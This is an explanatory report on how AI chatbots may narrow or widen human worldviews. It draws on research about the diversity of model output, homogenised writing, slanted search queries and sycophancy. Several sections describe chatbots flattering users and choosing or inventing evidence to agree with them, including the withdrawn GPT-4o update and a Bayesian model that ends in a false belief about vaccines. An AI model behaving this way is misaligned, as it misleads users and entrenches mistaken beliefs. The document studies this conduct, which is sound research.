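# How reliance on AI may narrow or widen human worldviews over time

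## What does it mean for people's views to narrow or widen?

A worldview is a person's connected set of beliefs about how the world is and what matters in it. People form theirs from family, school, books, friends and the news, and in the past few years also from conversations with AI systems. An epistemic trajectory is how a person's or a society's beliefs, and their ways of forming them, change over time ("epistemic" means related to knowledge and belief).

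AI's effect on those trajectories matters because so many people use it. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Some fear that if so many people consult only a few systems, they will have fewer ideas between them. Others hope that each person will encounter more ideas than before. Both could be right, because "narrowing" can refer to one person's views or to the range of views across a population.

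### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that continues text. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The training text therefore shapes which continuations are likely. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) points out that a model trained mostly on legal texts relates concepts to one another very differently from a model trained on biology.

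Developers then adjust the base model. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says the company first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some of those scores reflect what people like, and people tend to like agreement, so this training risks producing sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it. One change in the update was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

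Personalisation comes last, and means fitting answers to what the system knows about the user. In the simplest arrangement, the product saves notes from earlier conversations (its "memory") and gives them to the model along with the new question, so two people who type the same words can get different replies. The amount of personal material available is growing. OpenAI's newer agents, called dots, can watch a subscriber's email and calendar and act without a prompt. Personalisation therefore works against shared training, which makes answers more alike, and it is not obvious in advance which effect will be stronger.

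A chatbot gives the user a single composed answer, unlike a search engine or a social feed. A page of search results puts several named sources side by side, and a reader who opens two of them may find that they disagree. A social feed shows posts by many people, in an order set by the platform's software. A chatbot selects and reconciles views before the user sees the answer, which may give no sign that a view is missing. But the user can ask a chatbot for the best case against its answer, or for the same point in simpler words, which isn't possible with a list of links.

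### One person's range and the differences between people

Suppose a hundred people are thinking about what prisons are for, and they have four views to choose from: to punish, to deter, to reform offenders, and to keep dangerous people away from everyone else. Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, measures how widely their attention is spread over the four views. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which view someone has in mind. If the four views are equally common, it takes two questions ("Is it one of the first two?", then one more), so the entropy is 2 bits. If everyone has the same view in mind, no questions are needed and the entropy is 0.

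As a formula, where each *p* is the share of attention that one view gets:

H = the sum, over all the views, of *p* × log₂(1/*p*)

Four shares of a quarter each give 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits.

One can calculate the spread of each person's attention and average the results over the hundred people, or pool everyone's attention and calculate the spread of the whole. The difference between the pooled figure and the average individual figure measures how much people differ from one another.

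| Situation | Within each person | Between people | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person considers one view only, 25 people per view | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Everyone weighs all four views equally | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Two camps of 50, each weighing its own two views equally | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Everyone considers the same single view | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

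The top row shows isolation, where the population keeps its full range of views but no individual has any range. In the second row, people are all alike, and each considers the whole question. Only the bottom row is narrow both across the population and within each person. Pooling people's answers would give the same 2 bits for each of the first three rows, so a wide spread of opinion in a country is no evidence that its citizens understand one another's positions. Growing similarity is also no evidence that individuals' views have narrowed, since people could become more alike because each of them had taken in more.

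Homogenisation means people becoming more alike in what they say or believe, which is a fall in the "between people" column. Each person's own range of views can widen at the same time, as in a move from isolation to the uniform but wide case. Something similar may already be happening in creative work. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) cites earlier studies of fiction writing and product design in which AI raised individual creativity but reduced collective diversity. Creativity is not the same as range of views, but the pattern shows that the two levels need to be measured separately.

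Fragmentation means that a population splits into groups that share few facts, sources or standards of evidence. The two camps in the table show part of this. Entropy measures which views people weigh, but not whether the camps could still agree on what would settle the matter, and losing that ability is arguably the worse loss.

The measure has other limits. It can give a low score to an answer that mentions every view. Suppose an answer covers all four purposes of prison but gives deterrence 85 per cent of the weight and the others 5 per cent each. Its entropy is about 0.85 bits. Ecologists often convert entropy into an effective number of equally common species, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes the same conversion for AI models. The result here is about 1.8 views, so the answer has less breadth than one that treats just two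 views evenly. Someone must also decide what counts as a different view. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) counts only substantively different valid knowledge, because new wording alone should not qualify. It treats as a separate question when there should be several valid answers, as there are for the purpose of prison but not for 7 times 8.

A person can weigh a view without accepting it. They can consider all four purposes carefully and still firmly support one. A person's views therefore narrow when they understand and take seriously a smaller range of views than before, and a population's views narrow when its members hold a smaller range between them.

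### Bubbles and echo chambers

Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles can both narrow the range of views a person takes seriously. They are quite different, though popular writing tends to conflate them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguished them in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020).

People in an epistemic bubble do not hear other views, and this can happen without anyone intending it. Nguyen imagines a social network of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics who care about opera, ballet and avant-garde art. A member would learn all about the New York art scene but might miss what was new in rap, or the country's slide into fascism, even though every source in the network is good. Bubbles form because people seek out the like-minded and because other parties filter what reaches them. Citing Boaz Miller and Isaac Record, Nguyen notes that internet search filters are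 individual and secret, which makes it hard for users to allow for them. The same difficulty applies to a personalised chatbot, perhaps more strongly, because it gives a composed answer rather than a list of results that users can look through.

People in an echo chamber hear other views, but insiders have already discredited the sources. Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community whose members trust each other far more than they trust outsiders, and must hold certain core beliefs to belong, including reasons for that difference in trust. His definition draws on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose steady attacks on the "mainstream media" gave listeners reasons to dismiss almost everyone but him and a few approved allies.

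More sources will cure a bubble, because its members have no prior reason to reject what they missed. The same sources can strengthen an echo chamber. In Nguyen's hypothetical example, a cult leader teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control all outsiders and will make them deny that the ghosts exist. When an outsider denies it, the followers hear exactly what their leader predicted, which gives them some reason to trust him more. Endre Begby, another philosopher, calls this evidential preemption. It has also worked in real life. Members of an online forum believed that a pizza restaurant housed a child-trafficking ring. One of them, Edgar Welch, went in with an assault rifle, found no captive children and gave himself up to the police. Other members took his report as evidence that he was a paid actor.

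The distinction also changes how to read the data on media habits. Some researchers have concluded that fears about bubbles and echo chambers are overblown, since liberals and conservatives visit many of the same news sites for similar lengths of time. Nguyen replies that these figures are evidence only against bubbles. The prison example shows why, since an echo-chamber member might be able to recite all four views but give three of them no weight. This person's range is 2 bits when measured by what they have read, but zero when measured by what they take seriously.

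How easily an epistemic bubble bursts depends partly on how it is defined. *The myth of the good epistemic bubble* compares Nguyen's account with Elizabeth Anderson's 2021 account, in which a bubble's members lack certain internal dispositions and so tend to "resist correction" of false claims that circulate among them. More sources would not be enough to burst a bubble of that kind. Echo chambers are faulty because they discredit outsiders for being outsiders, whatever their record. Distrust is not a fault in itself, and Nguyen observes that an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise would have done well to think most people around him untrustworthy. Repairing the effects of an echo chamber has to start with trust, and Nguyen doubts that many people can manage the repair, since it may mean rebuilding a whole system of belief.

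### When narrowing is an improvement

When a population stops believing that smoking is harmless, any measure of the diversity of its views will show a loss, but few people would want the old belief back. Even John Stuart Mill, the classic defender of dissent, called the "gradual narrowing of the bounds of diversity of opinion" both inevitable and indispensable in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that one could almost measure human well-being by the number and gravity of the truths that nobody contests any longer. He considered the consolidation of opinion good when the opinion is true and dangerous when it is false.

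Mill thought that even in the good case, people who never have to defend a belief come to hold it as a formula, with little grasp of what it means or what supports it. He wanted teachers to find a substitute for the missing opponent, as Socrates' questioning had once been, and a chatbot that argues the other side on request is an obvious candidate today. He also thought that rival doctrines most often each hold part of the truth. The purposes of prison seem to be an example. A society that settled on deterrence alone might have picked the best of the four, but it would still miss what is true in the other three.

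Entropy is zero whether a population unites on a truth or on a mistake. Agreement is good evidence when people make their errors independently, because the errors tend to cancel out when one pools their judgements, but it may be very weak evidence when people copy. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's image of a reader who goes through a stack of identical newspapers and grows more confident with each copy. Thirty colleagues who ask the same chatbot a question and get the same answer could be in that reader's position without knowing it. Agreement can still carry weight when people copy, though, if they had good grounds for choosing whom to trust, as most scientists did when they accepted climate findings without analysing the data themselves. The weight of the thirty colleagues' agreement likewise depends largely on whether they had good grounds for trusting the chatbot.

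It also matters when views narrow. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) reviews research on social influence, which finds that groups whose members see one another's answers can lose their diversity of views and agree too soon. According to the same research, disagreement helps a group while it is still working on a problem but does harm if someone forces it to continue after the group has good reason to agree.

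### Lock-in, and what would count as a good worldview

Most narrowing is reversible. Fashions in ideas pass, and so do some orthodoxies. Lock-in is a state in which one set of beliefs or values is dominant and very hard to displace. One proposed route to it is a feedback loop in which AI models learn from people, influence them, and then learn from them again. Well-tested knowledge is also hard to displace, but that is because nobody has found strong evidence against it, and such evidence would still overturn it.

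The word "sustainable" has no settled technical meaning when applied to worldviews. One workable definition is that a worldview is sustainable if it survives evidence, criticism and changed circumstances without anyone shielding it from them. Survival alone is too weak a test, because views held in echo chambers survive criticism very well. A belief that has never faced serious criticism does not meet the definition either, however long people have held it.

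The meaning of "horizon-expanding" is no more settled. A reasonable definition of it, and of widening in general, is an increase in the range of views, evidence and questions that a person can understand and weigh, whether or not their conclusions change. Someone who learns to state the case for the party she has always voted against, in terms its supporters would accept, has widened her view even if she votes as before. A person can meet one of the two ideals without meeting the other. A farmer's beliefs about soil and weather may have held up through forty years of hard tests but cover little else, while a first-year philosophy student may meet a dozen new positions and not yet hold one that would withstand sustained argument.

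## Do AI systems offer people a narrower range of ideas?

People can only consider the ideas they encounter. A very large study led from Copenhagen counted how many different claims chatbots and search engines offer.

### Counting the claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 language models about 155 topics. The models came from four families: OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Thirty topics were general, such as democracy and plastic waste. The rest were people and events from 12 countries, such as the Partition of India and the Gwangju uprising in South Korea. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests on every topic, once from its training alone and once with web pages provided, for a total of about 1.7 million answers.

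A language model then split the answers into single claims, about 70 million in all. The researchers counted two claims as the same if a program judged that each followed from the other. "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation therefore count as different claims, although the pair scores 0.94 out of 1 on a common measure of textual similarity.

The score for each topic is the effective number from the prison example, which ecologists call Hill-Shannon diversity:

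D = exp(the sum, over all the different claims, of *p* × ln(1/*p*))

Here *p* is one claim's share of the output, and a score of 500 means the output is as varied as 500 equally common claims would be. Small samples make a varied source look less varied than it is, because they miss many of its rarer claims. The researchers therefore estimated how much of each source's full range of claims they had sampled, and cut down the larger samples to make the comparison fairer.

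They compared the models' answers with the text of up to 40 top Google results for each topic. Search averaged 3,110 effective claims, and GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621. Search was therefore at least 18.7 per cent more varied than GPT-5, and GPT-5 was about 16 per cent less varied than search. (The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reverses the comparison and gives 18.7 per cent as GPT-5's shortfall.) The gap is a minimum because the 40 pages captured a smaller share of what is on the web than the answers did of what the models could produce.

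GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as the GPT-4o version released a year earlier, and newer models' output was generally more varied than that of older ones in every family except Qwen. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the newest model in the study, so later models may have closed the gap. Smaller models also tended to produce more varied output than larger ones. The researchers suspect that larger models memorise more, so that different wordings of a request bring back the same material.

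Giving a model web pages to draw on raised its average score from about 940 to about 1,600. Scores rose more for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for topics from the other countries, probably because the researchers ran their searches from the United States and found less varied pages on the other countries' topics. The gain could disappear if AI-written text fills the web.

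The claims that models omit also follow a pattern. Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local languages of eight countries. For five countries, the answers reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones, and for none did they reflect the local articles significantly more. The requests were all in English, so people who ask in another language might get different answers.

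A claim is much smaller than a view, however. An answer that adds the dates of three battles gains three claims but no new opinion about the war, so part of the jump from GPT-4o to GPT-5 could be extra detail. Some of the variety may also be error, because the researchers did not check whether claims were true. A false statement such as "Claude Shannon is the father of quantum theory" would count as one more claim. Such errors matter most for the finding about small models, which tend to get more facts wrong. They are less likely to explain the rise over time, because newer models generally make fewer mistakes.

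### Different models, similar answers

Asking a second chatbot helps a person who distrusts the first only if the two give different answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 requests with no single right answer, taken from real conversations with GPT-4. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and scored the lists for similarity. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

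When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". When 25 models were asked to write a metaphor about time, most answers described time as a river, and a smaller group described it as a weaver.

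*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that randomly paired answers are the wrong comparison. Two metaphors about time share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. The paper found that 20 to 32 per cent of answer pairs that gave different ideas in reply to the same request still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real, but a score of 0.8 is poor evidence that two answers contain the same idea.

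They also found that time was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried. But the river still appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers about time that they collected from a different set of models. Among the answers that settled on a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86. The objection therefore weakens the general claim more than it weakens the famous example.

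Neither group asked people to write metaphors, so neither could say whether people would have done better. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett did compare chatbots with people, on different tasks. They gave 22 chatbots and 102 people the same tests of verbal creativity, such as thinking of new uses for an object (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). On most tests, a typical chatbot did as well as the average person or slightly better. But on every test, the chatbots' answers were significantly more alike than the people's.

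### Why models give similar answers

In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, Sandra Matz, a computational social scientist at Columbia Business School, explained this narrowing by saying that a language model predicts the most likely next word and "by definition, that's average". This is only part of the explanation. Suppose that 60 people in 100 would compare time to a river and the other 40 would each think of something else. A model that had learned those odds and picked its answers at random according to them would compare time to a river 60 per cent of the time, and its answers would be as varied as the people's.

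Answers become more uniform when a system gives the most common one more often than people do. Salon (2025) describes an informal trial in which ChatGPT recommended an ice cream flavour to each of 100 imaginary Baskin-Robbins customers, and 96 times it chose one of the two most popular flavours. Real customers probably order those two less often.

The way software picks tokens is one cause of the narrower range. Under a common setting called top-p, the software keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough to make up a fixed share of the probability, and discards the rest, which removes unusual continuations. Wright's group and Jiang's group both set that share at 90 per cent.

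Reward training probably narrows the range of ideas further. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers and compared their ratings with those of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The ratings agreed less closely when people thought the answers were about equally good or disagreed with one another. A reward model may therefore score one answer well above others that people like equally, and training would then make that answer more common.

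Neither cause explains why different companies' models favour the same answer. Overlapping training data might explain it, and so might training one model on another's output. Jiang and colleagues suggested both explanations but did not test them, and companies keep most details of their training secret.

More randomness does not seem to help much. Jiang and colleagues tried a method meant to increase variety, but 61 per cent of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8 for similarity. When Wenger and Kenett turned up the randomness, the chatbots wrote nonsense. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the request worked better, reliably making answers more varied. The rarer ideas are evidently still in the models, but users have to know to ask for them, and people who want a quick answer seldom ask again.

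### What people write with AI's help

In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), Zhivar Sourati, Morteza Dehghani and colleagues argue that models favour common patterns in language, perspective and reasoning, and that people who write and solve problems with them pick those patterns up. One way this could happen, according to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbots Could Be Making Personal Expression Less Personal*, is that people often settle for a suggestion that feels good enough, which gives the chatbot more influence over where their thinking goes next. Some standardisation is useful because it makes people easier to understand. Julia Grimmett of the University of Southern California notes that *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published Sourati and colleagues' paper in March 2026 as an opinion piece. Its case therefore rests on other people's experiments.

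There is good evidence of narrowing in writing style. Sourati and another group of colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and had three models rewrite thousands of them. The rewriting cut variation in the texts' complexity by 21 to 50 per cent, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In 87 per cent of cases, the new version scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the original. Apparently, people could come to sound alike while still saying different things. But a high score doesn't guarantee that the meaning survived, because the two opposite sentences about Shannon scored 0.94 on a measure of this type.

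In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which some people wrote stories with AI's help and others wrote alone. *AI and jobs* (2025) recounts that evaluators found the AI-assisted stories more creative and enjoyable, but that these stories were also significantly more like one another. Each writer had a good reason to use AI, even though its use by so many of them made the collection less varied.

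Later work mostly supports the result. Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer combined 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. Dolan reports that AI-assisted work was more alike overall, most clearly when people had to find ideas for a defined problem, such as improving public transport. Outside the laboratory, the effect was small but significant. In a few studies, it carried over to later tasks that people did without AI. That would be important if it holds up, but there are too few studies to be sure.

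Which part of the work the AI does seems to matter a great deal. In an experiment on metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* compared people who wrote alone, people who got their ideas from an AI, and people who used the AI to polish their own ideas.

In the 2026 experiment, the collection of metaphors was least varied when the AI supplied the ideas and kept its breadth when the AI only did the polishing. This suggests that asking a chatbot what to say narrows the range of ideas more than asking it to fix grammar. Variety among the assistants may also help, as *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) argues in its title.

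*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that existing studies cover only a small number of fixed tasks, AI set-ups and groups of users. The stories in these experiments also don't necessarily reflect their writers' beliefs, because a writer can borrow a plot from a chatbot without changing her views.

### Choices within a person's own tastes

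Most of this research compares people with one another. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) also measured the range of choices within each person, using AI agents that choose on someone's behalf.

Their first study used data from 1,000 American Facebook users. The researchers paired up pages that each user already followed, and GPT-4o picked one page from each pair. A generic agent had no information about the user, while a personalised agent had the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a summary of their status updates. The researchers compared the agents' picks with random picks from the same pairs. Every option was something the user already liked, so the study measured which of a person's own tastes an agent favours.

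In the second study, 348 people each chose films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and agents running on GPT-5-mini chose from the same lists. This time the personalised agent used a summary of the person's ChatGPT history.

The table shows how the agents' choices differed from the comparison, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 is a large one. "Psychological variety" means how much followers' personalities differed between the chosen pages or, in the second study, how far apart the embeddings of the chosen items were.

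| Study and agent | How unusual the choices were | Variety of topics | Psychological variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages, generic | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| Facebook pages, personalised | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Films, books and podcasts, generic | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Films, books and podcasts, personalised | +0.74 | no clear difference | −0.18 |

Generic agents pulled everyone towards popular choices, very strongly in the second study. But in that study they also gave each person a more varied selection than the person had chosen. Personalised agents preserved more of the differences between people, but in both studies they reduced at least one kind of variety within each person's selection. For example, someone who likes crime dramas and the occasional documentary might get only crime dramas. The narrowing was worse when agents picked items one at a time, or when they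 worked from the person's earlier choices of the same kind of item.

Delegation seems to matter. Some participants in the second study saw lists that ChatGPT had sorted, but they could still browse everything and choose for themselves. Their choices were about as varied as those of people who saw the lists in random order. The study was about entertainment, and an agent that picks conventional films will not necessarily steer people towards conventional politics.

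### What a fair comparison would measure

The Copenhagen group's search score covers everything on as many as 40 pages, but few people read that much about democracy. A searcher who opens only the top two results may meet fewer claims than a chatbot would include in one summary. If millions of people open the same two, the range across the population will also be narrow. The score for each model has a similar problem, since it pools answers to 200 requests and most users make one or two. A model could get the same score with broad answers that overlap or with narrow answers that differ from each other, but the effect on an individual reader would be very different.

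A fairer test would track what people read. Researchers could give a few thousand people a question that matters to them and randomly assign them to use a chatbot, a search engine or both for the same length of time. The chatbot users should be free to ask follow-up questions, since that is one of a chatbot's main advantages. The researchers would record every passage each person read and split it into claims, as Wright and colleagues did. They would then remove the false claims and group the rest by the position they support, so that separate facts, such as dates, would not count as separate views.

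Researchers could calculate the spread for each person and for the whole group. Some days later, they would ask everyone to describe, without help, the positions a reasonable person might hold and the best argument for each. Asking the same question before the test would show what people already knew.

A comparison of chatbot users with search engine users would need both individual and group results. Chatbot users might each describe more positions than a typical search engine user, but if they all describe the same ones, the group could miss rare views that only a few search engine users would have found.

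## Does talking to an AI make people surer of what they already think?

A person who talks to a chatbot may come away surer of her opinion without learning anything that supports it. She may ask questions that assume she is right and get answers that assume the same, or the system may agree with her because its training rewarded answers that users liked. People can also adopt views from the AI, which is a separate problem.

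Good evidence ought to make people surer. Becoming surer than the evidence justifies is a kind of narrowing, because a person who is almost certain that prisons exist to deter crime has little reason to take the other three purposes seriously. Her neighbour may grow just as certain that prisons exist to reform offenders. This entrenchment narrows each person's views but keeps people different from one another, so it works against homogenisation.

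### Questions that lean one way

Someone who worries about coffee may search for "caffeine health risks", while someone who loves it searches for "caffeine health benefits". A system that returns the most relevant results will give them different evidence. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested this effect in 21 studies with 9,906 people.

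The researchers first asked 768 people what they believed about topics such as caffeine, nuclear energy and future crime rates, and what search term they would use for each. Depending on the topic, between 9 and 34 per cent of the terms leaned towards one answer. People's terms tended to lean towards what they already believed, but only weakly, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was 0.34 when another 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 per cent of this second group said they had wanted to confirm what they already believed, so most of the leaning was probably unintentional.

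The researchers then randomly assigned people opposite search terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". After searching Google, the two groups differed in their beliefs in the direction of their assigned terms on all six topics, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. In a similar test, 774 people read answers from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. The gap was about half a standard deviation for gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. The gap with Google had been much larger for nuclear energy, smaller for crime and about the same for gas prices, so neither tool consistently produced the larger gap.

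The search terms people choose for themselves are less slanted than these assigned ones. In one study, 751 people searched Google for information about caffeine, half with their own terms and half with "caffeine health benefits and risks". Earlier beliefs predicted later ones with a slope of 0.64 in the first group and 0.55 in the second. The direction of people's search terms accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7 per cent. Most people who still held their old view had apparently kept it regardless of the terms they chose.

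Telling people to search again did not help. Asking them beforehand how the opposite search might have changed their minds roughly halved the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks.

Changing the answers worked better. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version gave the most relevant answer, and the other gave a balanced answer with several perspectives, both within a limit of about 250 words. People who got the broader answer had a more positive view of ageing afterwards (3.98 against 3.40 on the rating scale) and found the answer just as useful and relevant. Breadth therefore influenced the average belief, but the study does not show that people with opposite initial views moved closer together or that anyone could explain more positions than before. Leung and Urminsky also warn that broader answers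 may change beliefs less on political topics, where people resist changing their minds.

### Do people search differently when they chat?

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, compared web search with chat, using systems that are now several model generations old. They asked 115 Americans to research a disputed policy, such as universal health care or forgiveness of student debt. Some used a web search page and others used a chatbot, with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents for each topic.

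People's queries leaned further towards their own side when they used a chatbot than when they used web search. The average score for this lean was 1.5 per cent for web search and 15 to 16 per cent for the two chatbots. Chat users wrote longer and more expressive queries, and some included their opinions. One complained that American colleges were greedy and overpriced before asking about student debt.

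Chat users' attitudes did not change, and their essays were no more one-sided than those of web searchers. A difference appeared only when everyone rated two new articles, one from each side. On a five-point scale, chat users agreed with the article on their own side 1.8 to 1.9 points more than with the other, compared with 0.8 points more for web searchers. The balanced answers seem to have limited the effect of the slanted questions without removing it.

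In a follow-up with 223 people, the researchers compared the balanced chatbots with ones they built to take sides. When the chatbot took the user's side, the lean in queries rose to 43 per cent. Attitudes moved further in the direction people already favoured, by 0.27 points on a six-point scale, although the difference from the balanced chatbot fell just short of statistical significance. Users did not rate this chatbot as significantly more biased than the balanced one, but they noticed the bias when a chatbot argued against them. Links to sources made little difference, perhaps because people opened fewer than one per session on average.

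### Answers that agree with the user

A sycophantic chatbot can entrench a user's view even when she asks a neutral question, if she has revealed what she thinks. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also strengthened people's belief that they were better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. The study had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost reported on it.

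The researchers also separated the effects of praise and content. One-sided facts made people's views more extreme and more certain, while validation increased their enjoyment. A chatbot might therefore be able to treat users warmly without entrenching their views, as long as it gave them the facts on both sides.

The evidence is more detailed for personal disputes, where it is harder to check who is right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where users judge whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers chose only disputes in which forum users had judged the poster to be at fault. Participants then read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the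 third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

The table shows how ratings after sycophantic replies differed from ratings after the other replies, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the warmth of the reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
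| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

A friendlier style did not significantly change either result, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people knew far more about their own disputes than the chatbot did. Even in those conflicts, sycophancy raised people's belief that they were right by about 25 per cent and cut their willingness to make amends by about 10 per cent.

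Some of that difference may come from the comparison chatbot. According to an earlier version of the work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the researchers told the sycophantic chatbot in the live study to treat the user's actions as justified, and the comparison chatbot to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". No group talked to a neutral chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer and how much from criticism making them less sure. Rathje and colleagues' results suggest that both happen.

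The same paper reports that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the dispute less often and were less likely to address that person's perspective. This is a direct form of narrowing within one person, because someone who asks for advice about a quarrel usually needs to hear how it looks from the other side.

### How users rate flattery

People preferred chatbots that flattered them. In Cheng and colleagues' live study, users rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again for similar questions. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones, and considered the sycophantic ones unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

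This mistake about bias probably makes flattery more effective. People can easily discount a friend who always takes their side, but they often expect a machine to be neutral. When Cheng and colleagues varied the apparent source of the reply, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Users' approval can also influence training, as it did for the April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew. A shared liking for an agreeable AI might also help hold a group together.

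But these experiments mostly offered a choice between agreement and opposition. Leung and Urminsky's participants found balanced answers just as useful as narrow ones. People may dislike being contradicted much more than hearing a second point of view. If so, a company could make its AI's answers less one-sided without losing many users.

### How true facts can mislead a careful reasoner

It is tempting to blame entrenchment on lazy thinking. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model to find out whether a perfectly rational user would be safe. An ideal Bayesian reasoner changes her confidence exactly as much as probability theory says each piece of evidence warrants. In the model, such a user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and they are in fact safe. Each round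 of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current confidence. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence. Each one points to the truth 60 per cent of the time and away from it 40 per cent of the time.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and may invent it.
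4. The user updates her confidence, and the next round begins.

The chatbot approves whatever the user said last, without steering her toward any particular view. The problem comes from the feedback loop, in which each supportive reply makes her more likely to repeat the opinion that prompted it.

Selection alone can do this, even if the chatbot never invents anything. Suppose, as before, that 60 per cent of reports point to vaccines being safe and 40 per cent to their being dangerous. The user keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous, and in each round the chatbot picks the more agreeable of two true reports. Both reports point to safety 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the time, so she hears a report of danger in 64 per cent of rounds rather than 40 per cent.

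If she believes the chatbot is impartial, each report of danger multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. (Odds of 3 to 1 are the same as 75 per cent confidence.) In 25 rounds she would on average hear 16 reports of danger and 9 of safety. Starting from even odds, she would end at:

1.5^(16 − 9) = 1.5^7 ≈ 17 to 1

The user ends up about 94 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous, which is false, even though the reports she received were true and her reasoning was sound. An impartial chatbot would on average have given her 10 reports of danger and 15 of safety, leaving her only about 12 per cent confident.

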